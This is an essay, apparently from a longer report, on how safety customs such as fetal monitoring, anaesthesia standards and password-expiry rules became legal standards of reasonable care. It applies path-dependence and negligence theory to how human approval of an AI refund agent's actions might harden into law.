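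ACOG's guideline now allows listening at intervals for low-risk patients who are not receiving oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. The guideline includes a notice that it is not a statement of the standard of care, but under the 2024 restatement a doctor who listens might still be able to rely on it. She could also call obstetricians to testify that listening is competent care. Under a strict custom rule, the guideline would count for much less than the 90 per cent.

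### Anaesthesia monitoring

In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 per cent of the malpractice payouts, according to Eichhorn (2020) in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. Some anaesthetists checked the patient about every five minutes and did a crossword in between. Some left the room while a ventilator breathed for the patient. Eichhorn chaired the Harvard committee that tried to stop this, so his history is an insider's account.

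*Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) traces the committee's work to questions from the university's malpractice self-insurer about whether major accidents were preventable. The committee wrote minimum standards in 1985 and published them in August 1986. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) used them as a template for the national standards it adopted that October.

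The national version required a qualified person in the room throughout every anaesthetic. It also required a continuous display of the heart's electrical activity, readings of blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, an oxygen analyser, and an alarm in case the ventilator became disconnected. The committee only "encouraged" the pulse oximeter, which estimates the blood's oxygen level by shining light through the skin, because many hospitals did not have one yet. The society made the oximeter compulsory in 1989.

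Harvard's original article of the same title (1986) reports that the committee had expected resistance but met none. One reason is that most American anaesthetists already did much of what the standards required. Like the radios on nine tugs in ten, the precautions were common before they were compulsory, and the standards mainly changed the practice of those who lagged behind. The committees also deliberately chose the words "standards of care" over "guidelines". Eichhorn writes that anyone who wilfully departed from them and injured a patient could expect to lose in court, an outcome the obstetricians' notice is meant to avoid.

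Insurers then rewarded the change by cutting malpractice premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists by 33 per cent in 1989 alone, and by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. Eichhorn treats the cuts as a kind of proof that the change worked, since insurers do not lower prices without a financial reason. The cuts are decent evidence that claims fell, but they do not establish why.

The accident counts are less impressive than the premiums. Eichhorn reviewed the insurer's files on about a million relatively healthy patients treated between 1976 and 1988. Islam and Auerbach report in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that he found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia, only one of them after the standards took effect in mid-1985. The difference was not statistically significant. If about a quarter of the patients were treated after that date and the accident rate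 had not changed, the expected number of accidents in the later period would be roughly three, and chance alone would produce one or none about one time in five.

Better training and safer drugs over the same years are rival explanations. Rough estimates of American deaths from general anaesthesia fell from about 5,000 a year in the 1970s to about half that in the 1980s. The source for the lower figure dates from 1985, before the national standards existed, which suggests that anaesthesia was already getting safer.

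### What the pulse oximetry trials found

Pulse oximetry is the only part of the anaesthesia standards that researchers have tested in large trials. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) covers five trials with a total of 22,992 patients. Of these, 20,802 were in a single Danish trial, which randomly assigned surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter.

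Staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen in 7.9 per cent of patients, compared with 0.4 per cent for staff without them. They responded, for example by giving more oxygen. Yet 10 per cent of the patients monitored with oximeters had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4 per cent of the others, and about 1 per cent of each group died in hospital. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5 to 8 per cent. Of the anaesthetists, 80 per cent felt more secure with an oximeter, and 18 per cent believed it had helped them avoid a serious event.

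The Danish staff caught almost twenty times as many cases of low oxygen, but their patients did no better. This complicates the success story, and it is a problem for anyone who judges oversight by how many problems it catches. If the retailer with the refund agent reported that its clerk had stopped twenty times as many errors this year, it would still need to show that fewer customers were harmed.

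The trial was too small to refute the Harvard committee's claim, which concerned rare catastrophes. At Harvard's rate of 11 in a million, one would expect about a quarter of one such accident among 20,802 patients. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* makes the same point about deaths during or soon after surgery, which are so rare that none of the trials was big enough to detect an effect on them. The trials suggest that oximeters do not noticeably reduce ordinary complications in well-staffed hospitals, but they do not show whether oximeters prevent disasters. I would still want one in the room, as most anaesthetists do. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* is about a device, though. No trial tested the rule that a qualified person must stay with the patient, and that rule may have mattered more.

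A better trial is unlikely, because a precaution is very hard to test once everyone regards it as the minimum. Pedersen and colleagues note that many anaesthetists in rich countries will not consider working without an oximeter, and Eichhorn thinks it would be unethical to leave a comparison group unmonitored.

### Comparing the two

The Harvard committee started from a list of accidents and chose precautions to match. If a ventilator hose comes off, an alarm sounds and someone reconnects it. Fetal monitoring started from a machine and a theory about what heart rates reveal. Staff often can't tell from the graph what to do, and the refund clerk's one-line approval prompt has the same defect. ACOG concedes that experts reading the same tracing disagree, that false alarms are common, and that a large middle category of tracings is "indeterminate". It recommends against relying mainly on computers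 to read them.

Obstetrics had better trial evidence than anaesthesia but changed less. Obstetricians carried on with continuous monitoring even though randomised trials showed that listening at intervals did about as well on most outcomes. Anaesthetists changed within a few years on the basis of insurance files and an argument. Who paid for failure probably explains part of this difference. Harvard insured itself, so it paid for accidents and could also demand precautions against them. In a maternity ward, the doctor and the hospital face the lawsuit if a baby suffers brain damage, while the mother bears most of the harm from an unnecessary caesarean and would struggle to prove that hers was unnecessary. Insurance premiums reflect only the harms that people sue over. They were a useful guide in anaesthesia because the worst harms there were also the most expensive for insurers.

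Both professions have revised their documents, mostly by adding to them. The ASA added pulse oximetry after three years and carbon dioxide monitoring later, and the obstetricians' college replaced its earlier bulletins in 2025. All the core requirements of 1986 remain. Eichhorn doubts that the ASA will ever write another "standard of care", because the legal consequences are so large. The ASA's newer documents are an improvement because they rest on systematic reviews of the evidence, but claimants' lawyers may treat them as standards anyway.

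The two practices differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which differences mattered. Two cases also cannot show how often an early practice becomes a poor standard. These two are well known because they lasted, and monitoring methods that hospitals tried and quietly dropped might suggest a different conclusion. No one can observe how American obstetrics would have developed if courts had treated doctors like tug owners, so the law's own contribution remains a guess.

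Legal compulsion is clearly not the whole explanation. The obstetricians' college permits listening instead of machine monitoring for low-risk women, and many states no longer treat custom as conclusive. But hospitals have bought the machines, trained their staff to read the graphs and arranged shifts around them, and going back to listening would mean hiring more nurses.

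## Theories of how early choices lock in, 1985 to 2011

Many practices persist after people have found alternatives because of costs like those that keep fetal monitors in maternity wards. Economists began to model this in the 1980s. Legal scholars and sociologists later looked for the same tendency in the law, and they disagree about whether it makes legal standards too strict or leaves them with little substance.

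### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence of changes as one in which events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars tended to jam when the typist struck keys in quick succession, and over the next six years he rearranged the keys to reduce the problem. Mechanics at Remington nearly finished the layout in 1873. They put every letter of TYPE WRITER in one row so that salesmen could type the brand name quickly.

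The United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars could not jam the way typebar machines did, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David attributed QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout most used in offices, and offices wanted machines their typists already knew, so each new user made QWERTY a little more attractive to the next. Typists also found it hard to relearn, whereas manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

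Similarly, new railway lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred a different one, according to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history. A railway whose gauge differed from its neighbours' might resort to makeshift fixes, such as the hardwood blocks and telegraph wire in *Titus v. Bradford*.

Organisations may have the same problem with their own procedures. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the information channels and codes an organisation needs to long-lived capital equipment. For the retailer with the refund agent, these channels and codes would include its manual, log format and rules about when a clerk should call a manager. Its auditor and insurer have to understand them too.

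### Two oversight designs in Arthur's model

Arthur (1989) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, firms arrive one at a time, in random order. Each picks the design that is worth more to it at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose that design A is an approval prompt and design B is a technical block on sensitive records. Half the firms value A at 10 and B at 8, perhaps because they already employ plenty of clerks. The other half, which have good engineers, value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a design's value, because suppliers improve it and experienced staff become easier to hire. If n_A firms have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, a firm with good engineers will choose A when

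8 + 0.5 n_A > 10 + 0.5 n_B, which means n_A − n_B > 4

When A leads by three adopters, this firm values A at 9.5 and B at 10, not counting what B's own adopters add to both sides. At a lead of four, it values them equally. At five, it values A half a point more than B, so even firms that naturally prefer B choose A. Their choices increase the lead, and every later firm chooses A. The reverse happens if B gets five ahead.

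Neither design starts with an advantage, so each wins half the time. But if the first firm prefers prompts, prompts win about 62 per cent of the time, and if the first three firms do, prompts win about 85 per cent of the time. These figures assume that a firm facing a tie tosses a coin. On average, one design locks in after about 20 firms have chosen. An observer who knew every firm's preferences could predict that one design would take over, but not which one.

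A small change to the numbers lets the worse design win. Suppose that every firm initially values the prompt at 10 and the block at 8, but each adopter adds 0.5 to the prompt and a full point to the block, because engineers learn more from each block they build. The first firm chooses the prompt, and so does every firm after it. The sixth firm gets 12.5 from the prompt. It would have got 13 from the block if the first five had chosen it, but none did, so the block is still worth only 8. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the model, pointed out that small subsidies cannot reverse such an outcome. At the start, a subsidy of just over 2 would have been enough for the first firm to choose the block. After 20 firms have adopted the prompt, it would take more than 12.

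These values are all to the deployer. If more recall warnings disappear with prompts than with blocks, the model's outcome stays the same unless customers leave or victims sue. A design can therefore be the best choice for every firm and still be worse for the public.

Negligence law can account for part of the 0.5 benefit from each adopter, because each firm that adopts a design makes it easier for the next to defend it as customary. This part shrinks as courts give less weight to custom. If the total benefit from each adopter fell from 0.5 to 0.1, a design would need a lead of more than 20 to lock in, which would take over 400 firms on average to reach. By this reasoning, the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* could delay lock-in long enough for someone to find out whether prompts work, but would not prevent it.

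The model leaves out firms' ability to wait, change their minds or pay others to join them. If the benefit of each extra adopter eventually fades, both designs can survive. A retailer can switch off an approval prompt in an afternoon, which is much easier than retraining a typist, but renegotiating an insurance policy that requires the prompt would take longer.

### What would count as harmful lock-in?

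In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) accepted that early choices have lasting effects but doubted that markets often get stuck with bad products. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, like parting one's hair on the left for life. In the second, people regret the choice later but could not have known better at the time. Only the third is a failure that somebody could have remedied, because people passed up a better option that was known and feasible, even counting the cost of switching.

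Liebowitz and Margolis accused David of using evidence for the weaker kinds of path dependence to make the strongest kind plausible. He had relied on wartime experiments by the US Navy, in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard recovered the cost within ten days of full-time work. If that were true, almost any large office could have profited by switching. Their earlier paper, *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), had already argued that the case for Dvorak's keyboard was weak, because Dvorak seemed to have been involved in the Navy's tests and a later government trial found no advantage in retraining.

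Video recorders had become the other standard example of lock-in, although their history is close to the opposite. Buyers abandoned the early leader, Sony's Betamax, because they wanted longer recordings. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977. VHS used a bigger cassette and could at first record for four hours, against two for Betamax. By mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. An online guide, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, names both QWERTY and VHS as inferior technologies that won. But in four comparisons by *Consumer Reports*, VHS had the better picture twice and Betamax once, and one was a draw.

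Liebowitz and Margolis thought such corrections were normal because anyone who knows of a better design can make money from it. The owner of the technical block, for example, could sell it to the first few retailers at a loss and recover the money from later ones. David (1997) replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that their three categories were of limited use to historians and misleading about policy.

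Their test is still a good one for claims about oversight. A critic of approval prompts would have to name a better design, show that firms had evidence for it at the time, account for the cost of switching, and show that firms kept the prompts anyway. Fetal monitoring may come close to meeting this test, and so may the rules that made office workers change their passwords every few months. To blame the law, the critic would also need evidence that firms would have dropped the prompts if not for legal reasons.

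Their confidence in markets is less convincing when strangers bear the harm. People who wanted longer recordings could buy a VHS machine, but the neighbour harmed by the kitchen fire has no such choice. Liability is supposed to correct this by making the retailer pay for the fire. But if courts measure care by what most retailers do, a bad design becomes harder to challenge in court as it spreads, and firms have less reason to abandon it.

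### Precedent and the order of cases

Oona Hathaway, an American law professor, applied these ideas to the courts in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001). Judges in common-law systems follow earlier decisions, so the order in which cases arrive can affect the resulting rule. Hathaway argued that chances for major change are brief and infrequent, and that they come when a new legal issue arises or when a legislature or higher court intervenes.

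AI agents raise new legal issues, so the first appeals could matter a great deal. Suppose the first involves a clerk who carefully reads 20 refund requests a day, and the judges write that approval by a trained employee is reasonable oversight. A retailer with 500 approval prompts a day will quote that sentence. If its own case had come first, the judges might have written about workload instead.

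Precedent constrains this question less than many others, because juries usually decide whether a company took reasonable care, and one jury's verdict does not bind the next. Even settled rules can be abandoned, as Maine's and Pennsylvania's opposite rules about custom were, but that took decades, and the old rules still bound defendants and claimants in the 1890s.

### Caution that becomes compulsory

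Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, described how the legal standard can rise without any judge deciding to raise it. A doctor examines a swollen lymph node and is almost certain it is only infected. She orders an ultrasound anyway, in case a jury later disagrees with her. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes customary, and a doctor who omits it risks a finding of negligence. The process repeats when cautious doctors start adding a biopsy.

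This process occurs only when the legal standard draws on what people actually do and people consistently do more than it demands. Gibson acknowledged that other forces also shape negligence law, since this process alone would push precautions to absurd levels. He expected the effect to be strongest in medicine, where courts defer most to custom, and his main example was fetal monitoring.

Gibson also used this argument against Epstein's defence of custom. Custom is most useful as a guide when the law is vague, but vague law also leads people to take more care than it requires. A court that then adopts their custom adopts this excess caution along with their expertise. Courts also do not always know what the custom is. Gibson cites a later analysis suggesting that many eye specialists did test patients under 40, contrary to the evidence in *Helling v. Carey*.

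Gibson's theory predicts that checks on AI agents will accumulate. A retailer worried about lawsuits might have a second clerk approve each refund, and once competitors copied the practice, a single approval would look careless.

But in a footnote he observes that the process can also lower a standard. He relies on earlier work by Calfee and Craswell, who found that people do more than a vague rule requires when extra care is cheap and they might be held liable even if they comply. They do less when taking less care saves a lot and they will probably escape liability. Keeping logs is cheap, so firms will probably keep more of them than they need. Careful reading by clerks is expensive, and the owner of a recalled heater may never find out why his warning did not arrive, so the same theory predicts that the standard for reading will fall.

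### The cost of a safer method

Extra checks are relatively easy to defend because the firm still does everything its competitors do, but replacing the usual method is riskier. In the main example in *Torts and Innovation*, a doctor invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. It costs the same as the usual treatment and leaves 2 per cent of patients with permanent damage, compared with 5 per cent. Among 1,000 patients, the new method would injure 20 people instead of 50. Yet doctors who used the old method might defeat all 50 claims by showing that they followed custom, while those who used the new one might lose all 20 and, at a hypothetical $100,000 per claim, pay $2 million.

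The essay probably overstates the danger for ordinary firms. Parchomovsky and Stein write that courts presume a defendant negligent if it departs from a safety custom, a stricter rule than Section 13 of the Restatement. Even so, a retailer that replaced its clerk with a technical block would need to prove the block was better, and it may have no record of how many errors the clerk missed.

They also predict that innovators will stick to small improvements on conventional methods. For agents, that would mean clearer summaries on approval prompts and perhaps a short delay before the approve button works, but few attempts to do without the prompt. They offer two remedies. The more radical is for courts to ignore custom and compare costs and benefits. The other is to give innovations the same legal status as customs. The radical remedy would make verdicts harder to predict, but they argue that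 one successful medical invention could be worth more than everything the custom rules achieve.

### Legal endogeneity

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, studied how American employers responded to the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination at work but did not explain in detail how to run a fair workplace. They adopted grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Managers came to regard these structures as compliance in themselves, and eventually judges did too. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations that are supposed to obey it. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of her later book on the theory, describes the resulting practices as appearing to prohibit discrimination while doing little to change it.

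In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for judicial deference, meaning that a judge inferred from the mere presence of such a structure that the employer had not discriminated. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the employees suing had little power, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motive.

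Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the employers' structures. The study used the same data set, so it is not independent confirmation. It also does not prove that deference decided the cases. Some employers with good procedures discriminate less, and a judge who thinks a claim is weak for other reasons may mention the grievance procedure without examining it closely.

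Written opinions are also unrepresentative of disputes, because most claims settle. Even so, a random sample of opinions covering 35 years is much better evidence than a few famous cases. It is the best evidence in any of these theories that courts can gradually come to accept organisations' practices as proof of compliance.

For AI agents, Edelman's theory predicts that firms will write an oversight policy, put someone in charge of it and keep a log of approvals. It also predicts that judges will accept these as oversight without asking how many errors anyone caught. This would hurt claimants like the man with the burnt kitchen, because he has little clout and nobody can check how carefully a clerk was reading one afternoon months ago.

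### Rising standards or hollow ones

Gibson and Edelman both start with a vague legal duty that people have to interpret. In Gibson's account, doctors do order the ultrasound, even if the patient does not need it, while in Edelman's, employers may adopt a policy that changes nothing. If Gibson is right about agents, a firm that keeps its 2026 routine will eventually lose in court because its competitors have added to theirs. Edelman's account implies that the firm can keep winning with the same routine, whether or not it works.

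Both could be right about the same retailer. A second approval prompt is easy to add in software, so a cautious firm might add one to every refund and edit, and the custom might rise from one approval to two. If the clerk still has only half an hour for the job, he now has about two seconds for each of 1,000 daily prompts. A court that counted approvals would conclude that the retailer had become more careful, although its customers might be less safe.

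Courts have a better chance of noticing cursory approvals of an AI agent's actions than they had of noticing that an anti-harassment policy was being ignored. A judge in 1985 could read an employer's policy but had no easy way to measure whether managers followed it. Approval software can record when each prompt appeared and when the clerk clicked. If the retailer keeps those records, the claimant's lawyer can ask for them and show the jury that the clerk took two seconds to approve.

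## Cybersecurity guidance and the duty of reasonable security, 2003 to 2026

American law rarely specifies how a company must secure its computers. The main federal statute bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and negligence law requires reasonable care. Officials, standards bodies and payment card companies have published far more detailed advice, much of which gained legal force before any legislature endorsed it. One piece of that advice, to change passwords every few months, turned out to be poor. Nearly every document in its history is dated, so we can measure how long the rule lasted after evidence against it appeared.

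### Settlements that lawyers read as precedent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The procedure it must follow to write general rules under that ban is so burdensome that by 2010 the agency had not used it for 32 years. It relied on individual cases instead, and nearly all of them settled.

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that these settlements work much like judges' decisions. Each one binds only the company that signs it. But the FTC publishes its complaint along with the settlement and rarely contradicts its earlier cases, so lawyers study the settlements "as if they were pronouncements by the Chairman of the Federal Reserve". A former official told Solove and Hartzog that the agency designs cases to send a message because it can pursue only a small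 fraction of offenders.

The earliest cases held companies to their own promises of security. The FTC then drew on industry standards and the more detailed rules for banks and hospitals to explain what "reasonable" security would have involved. Solove and Hartzog used the complaints to compile a long list of practices the agency had faulted, such as storing data unencrypted, failing to train staff and not requiring users to change their passwords. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told them that companies seldom had a serious argument that they had met industry norms. Industry custom therefore served as a minimum standard, and most of the companies the FTC pursued were well below it.

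In January 2009 a hacker broke into Twitter by running a program that tried thousands of passwords until it found an administrator's, a common dictionary word in lower case. Intruders then used Barack Obama's account to offer his followers a chance to win $500 of petrol. In April another hacker guessed an employee's administrative password after finding two similar ones in the employee's email. The FTC's complaint against Twitter, announced in June 2010, listed seven precautions that the company had neglected. One was to make administrative passwords expire, and the complaint gave every 90 days as an example.

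That precaution would probably have made little difference. A program that can guess one dictionary word can guess its replacement, and the second hacker succeeded because the employee's passwords resembled one another. Locking accounts after repeated failures, which was also on the list, would have been a much better defence against the first attack. The settlement required a security programme, with an outside audit every other year for ten years, but didn't impose a 90-day rule. However, a lawyer advising another company would also have read the complaint, which listed that rule among the precautions.

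### *Wyndham* and *LabMD*

Wyndham, a hotel company, fought the FTC instead of settling at once. Hackers had broken into its systems three times, beginning in April 2008. The FTC said Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network, let hotels store card details in readable text, and allowed some to keep default passwords. Wyndham replied that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

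A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). The judges held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not of the FTC's detailed views. The statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis close to the Carroll Towing formula, with stronger security as the precaution. The judges thought Wyndham should have realised after the second attack that it might fail such a test.

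The judges then used the FTC's voluntary advice to reinforce the point. The agency's 2007 guidebook for businesses did not describe any particular practice as compulsory, but it advised against many of the things Wyndham had allegedly done. The judges also included a table showing how closely a 2006 FTC complaint matched the one against Wyndham. But they considered the FTC's settlement orders "of little use" for working out what the statute required. In a footnote, they questioned whether it was fair to expect companies in 2008 to have read any of this material. When they asked how a company would have known to look at it, the FTC's lawyer could only say that a careful general counsel does.

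The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2015) advised companies to take guidance from settled cases as well as litigated ones, including both the complaints and the orders. Another firm, Orrick, described consent decrees, frameworks and guidelines as outlining "the contours of reasonableness" in *Third Circuit to Wyndham* (2015). Clients who followed this advice would have given the orders more weight than the judges did, much as Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity would predict.

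Wyndham settled in December 2015. Under the order, an annual certificate of compliance with the payment card industry's security standard would count as proof that Wyndham had the required security programme. At the time, that standard required new passwords every 90 days.

The FTC's most important defeat involved LabMD, a small medical laboratory whose patient records had leaked through a file-sharing program on an employee's computer. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a reasonable security programme. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Tjoflat assumed that the laboratory's carelessness was an unfair practice but threw out the order. In a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018), he objected that the order held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" instead of prohibiting a specific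 practice.

Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data security orders had similar wording, and predicted that future orders would have to address specific deficiencies. In 2020 the FTC announced that it had made its orders more specific by requiring measures such as encryption and yearly staff training. Specific orders are fairer to companies, which can tell what they have to do. But an order that names methods goes out of date faster than one that requires only reasonable security, and FTC orders commonly last 20 years.

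*LabMD* limits what the FTC can put in an order, but the agency can still give advice. Its *Start with Security* (2023) draws lessons for every business from more than 80 FTC cases.

### The NIST framework and *Dittman v. UPMC*

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that writes technical guidance and has no power to punish companies. In February 2014, at President Obama's request, it published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework for critical industries such as power and banking. The framework consists mainly of outcomes, grouped under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, by whatever method it chooses.

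In 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use the framework. It remained voluntary for most private companies, although Hurwitz and Lu observe that contracts, insurance and procurement can make a voluntary standard mandatory in practice. The framework can also serve as a benchmark in a negligence case, where an expert witness can go through its outcomes and identify those the defendant neglected.

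But a benchmark matters only if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees of a Pittsburgh medical group sued after thieves stole the personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former staff and used some of them to file false tax returns. The employees said their employer had not properly encrypted the data or set up adequate firewalls. The trial judge dismissed the case. He doubted that generally accepted standards of care existed, and he did not think juries hearing rival experts were a sensible way to create them.

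Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed his decision. It held that an employer that collects such data and keeps it on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. It also let the employees claim for purely financial losses. The same court had deferred to ordinary usage in *Titus v. Bradford*, but here it imposed a duty in a field where the trial judge could find no settled usage.

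The judges did not say what reasonable security would involve, and the parties later settled, so the trial judge's question remained open. The NIST framework is an obvious place for an expert to look for an answer.

### Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio's Data Protection Act, passed the same year, gives a business a defence to negligence and other tort claims over a data breach if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include the NIST framework and several more detailed catalogues. The payment card standard also counts, but only when combined with another framework. The business has to prove that it complied, and the defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

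The act expressly declines to set a minimum standard that every business must meet, so a company that ignores the frameworks loses the defence but is not negligent for that reason alone. When a framework is revised, a business has one year to conform to the new version. A company therefore can't rely indefinitely on the 2014 edition, but this requirement doesn't help if a bad rule stays in place.

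Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws. Connecticut and Texas passed weaker versions that protect companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Most data breach claims settle, so courts have had few chances to decide what counts as reasonable conformity.

### How forced password changes became a rule

The original argument for changing passwords regularly was sensible. A thief can use a stolen password only until the owner changes it, and frequent changes leave less time for guessing. In 1985 a US defence department guideline recommended changing passwords at least once a year.

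In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, drafted an appendix on passwords for a federal guideline published the next year. It included a method for estimating how hard a password was to guess over its lifetime, which gave extra credit to systems that required a mix of character types. By 2017 Burr regretted much of what he had written. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that year that he had asked to study real passwords on NIST's network, but the administrators had refused, and he had relied heavily on a paper from the mid-1980s.

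The card companies published their joint security standard in December 2004. Any shop that accepted cards had to follow it by contract. It required every password to contain letters and numbers and to be changed at least every 90 days. That interval probably came from existing office practice rather than just from Burr. Auditors already recognised the custom when NIST gave it federal authority.

The FTC then passed the advice on to businesses in general. An older edition of its *Protecting Personal Information* told them to "require frequent changes in passwords" and to insist on a mixture of letters, numbers and characters. By the time of the Twitter complaint, a company could find the same rule in its card contract, its audit and the federal government's advice. The three sources seemed to agree, but none of the organizations behind them had tested whether the rule worked.

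### What the studies found

In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina published a study of old passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts at their university, which had required users to change passwords every three months. They concentrated on 7,752 accounts for which they had cracked at least one earlier password. People tended to make small, predictable changes, such as raising a number by one or replacing an S with a dollar sign. For 17 per cent of these accounts, someone who knew the previous password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries. For 41 per cent, a computer could work out the next password from the previous one within three seconds if it had a stolen file of scrambled passwords to test guesses against. Lorrie Cranor, then the FTC's chief technologist, described the results on the agency's website in March 2016.

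These accounts came from one university, and the sample probably had too many people with weak passwords, since the researchers had to crack a password to include the account. Five guesses would not have been enough for 83 per cent of the accounts, so forced changes must have kept some thieves out.

Researchers at Carleton University in Canada later used mathematics to ask how much the practice could help even in good conditions. Suppose that an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, he is certain to find it. If the user picks a completely random new one each quarter, the attacker covers a quarter of the possibilities each time, and his chance of success over the year is

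1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 68 per cent

Changing the password more often hardly helps, because a thief's chance of guessing it never falls below about 63 per cent. Real users do worse, since their new passwords are not random. A thief who has already got in may also have installed software that records the next password as the user types it.

Cranor acknowledged that nobody had yet run a controlled study of how expiry rules affect the passwords people choose. By 2016 there was good evidence that forced password changes achieved little, but only suggestive evidence that they made security worse. She still recommended rules about length and complexity, so the case against requiring a mix of character types was less settled than the case against expiry.

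### Which rulebooks changed

NIST had already written in a 2009 publication on password management that expiry was ineffective against some kinds of attack and frustrated users. In June 2017 it reversed its advice, writing in new guidelines that organisations should not force periodic changes or require particular mixtures of characters, though they must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. In August 2025 it strengthened "should not" to "shall not".

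Other rulebooks changed more slowly. The card companies' standard did not offer an alternative to the 90-day password rule until March 2022, and shops could keep using the old edition until March 2024. The current edition of the FTC's guide calls for password changes "when appropriate, for example following a breach", but still tells companies to require letters, symbols and numbers in passwords.

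| Rulebook | Periodic changes | Mixed characters |
|---|---|---|
| NIST identity guidelines (2025) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| FTC business guide (current edition) | Only when appropriate | Recommended |
| Payment card standard (2024 edition) | Every 90 days if a password is the only check, unless the company continuously analyses the account's security | Letters and numbers required |
| North American power grid standard (CIP-007-6) | Every 15 months if a password is the only check | Three types of character required, where the equipment allows |
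| NIST rules for contractors (2020 edition, which the Pentagon's certification scheme uses) | No fixed interval | Minimum complexity required |

NIST kept the rule for about seven years after the North Carolina study, and the card standard kept it for more than eleven. A weaker form still applies to card payments and power companies. In the last row, a defence contractor has to enforce password complexity under one NIST document, while another forbids the usual way of doing so.

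### Why the rule outlived the evidence

NIST could change only its own guidelines. Other organizations that had adopted the same advice had to revise their documents through their own committees and on their own timetables. Summaries had to change too. Inside Privacy's *Key Information Security Pointers from the FTC's Stick with Security Guidance*, a law firm's digest of advice the FTC issued in 2017, still tells companies to "implement complex password requirements".

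A company that dropped the rule early also had to justify its decision, unlike one that kept it. Under the older card standard, a shop could substitute another control only if a legitimate technical or business reason prevented it from meeting the requirement. It then had to document the substitute and have an assessor check it. A belief that the requirement was bad for security did not clearly qualify. Microsoft described the same problem when it removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. It explained that if it recommended 60 days, auditors would mark down an organisation that had stronger protections but no expiry, and might push that organisation back to 60 days.

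The retailer with the refund agent could end up in this position. Suppose that NIST advised firms to have a person approve every change to a customer's record, and that the retailer's payment company, insurer and auditor all copied the advice into their own requirements. If a study then showed that clerks catch few errors, NIST could withdraw its advice. The other three would still require the approvals, and the retailer would have to persuade each of them separately that a technical block was better.

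Password expiry comes closer than the QWERTY keyboard to what Liebowitz and Margolis would accept as harmful lock-in. Until about 2010 people could reasonably have believed that it improved security. By 2017 they knew of better options, including longer passwords and a second check such as a code sent to a phone. A second check costs money, but an administrator can switch off expiry in minutes. For a company that already had good alternatives, audits and contracts must have caused much of the difficulty of switching, although habit and caution will have contributed.

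Courts had little to do with it. No well-known judgment holds a company negligent for failing to make people change their passwords, and under *The T.J. Hooper* a defendant could have argued that the custom was useless. Few companies had reason to make that argument in court when they could satisfy the auditor by leaving password expiry turned on.

### Naming outcomes instead of methods

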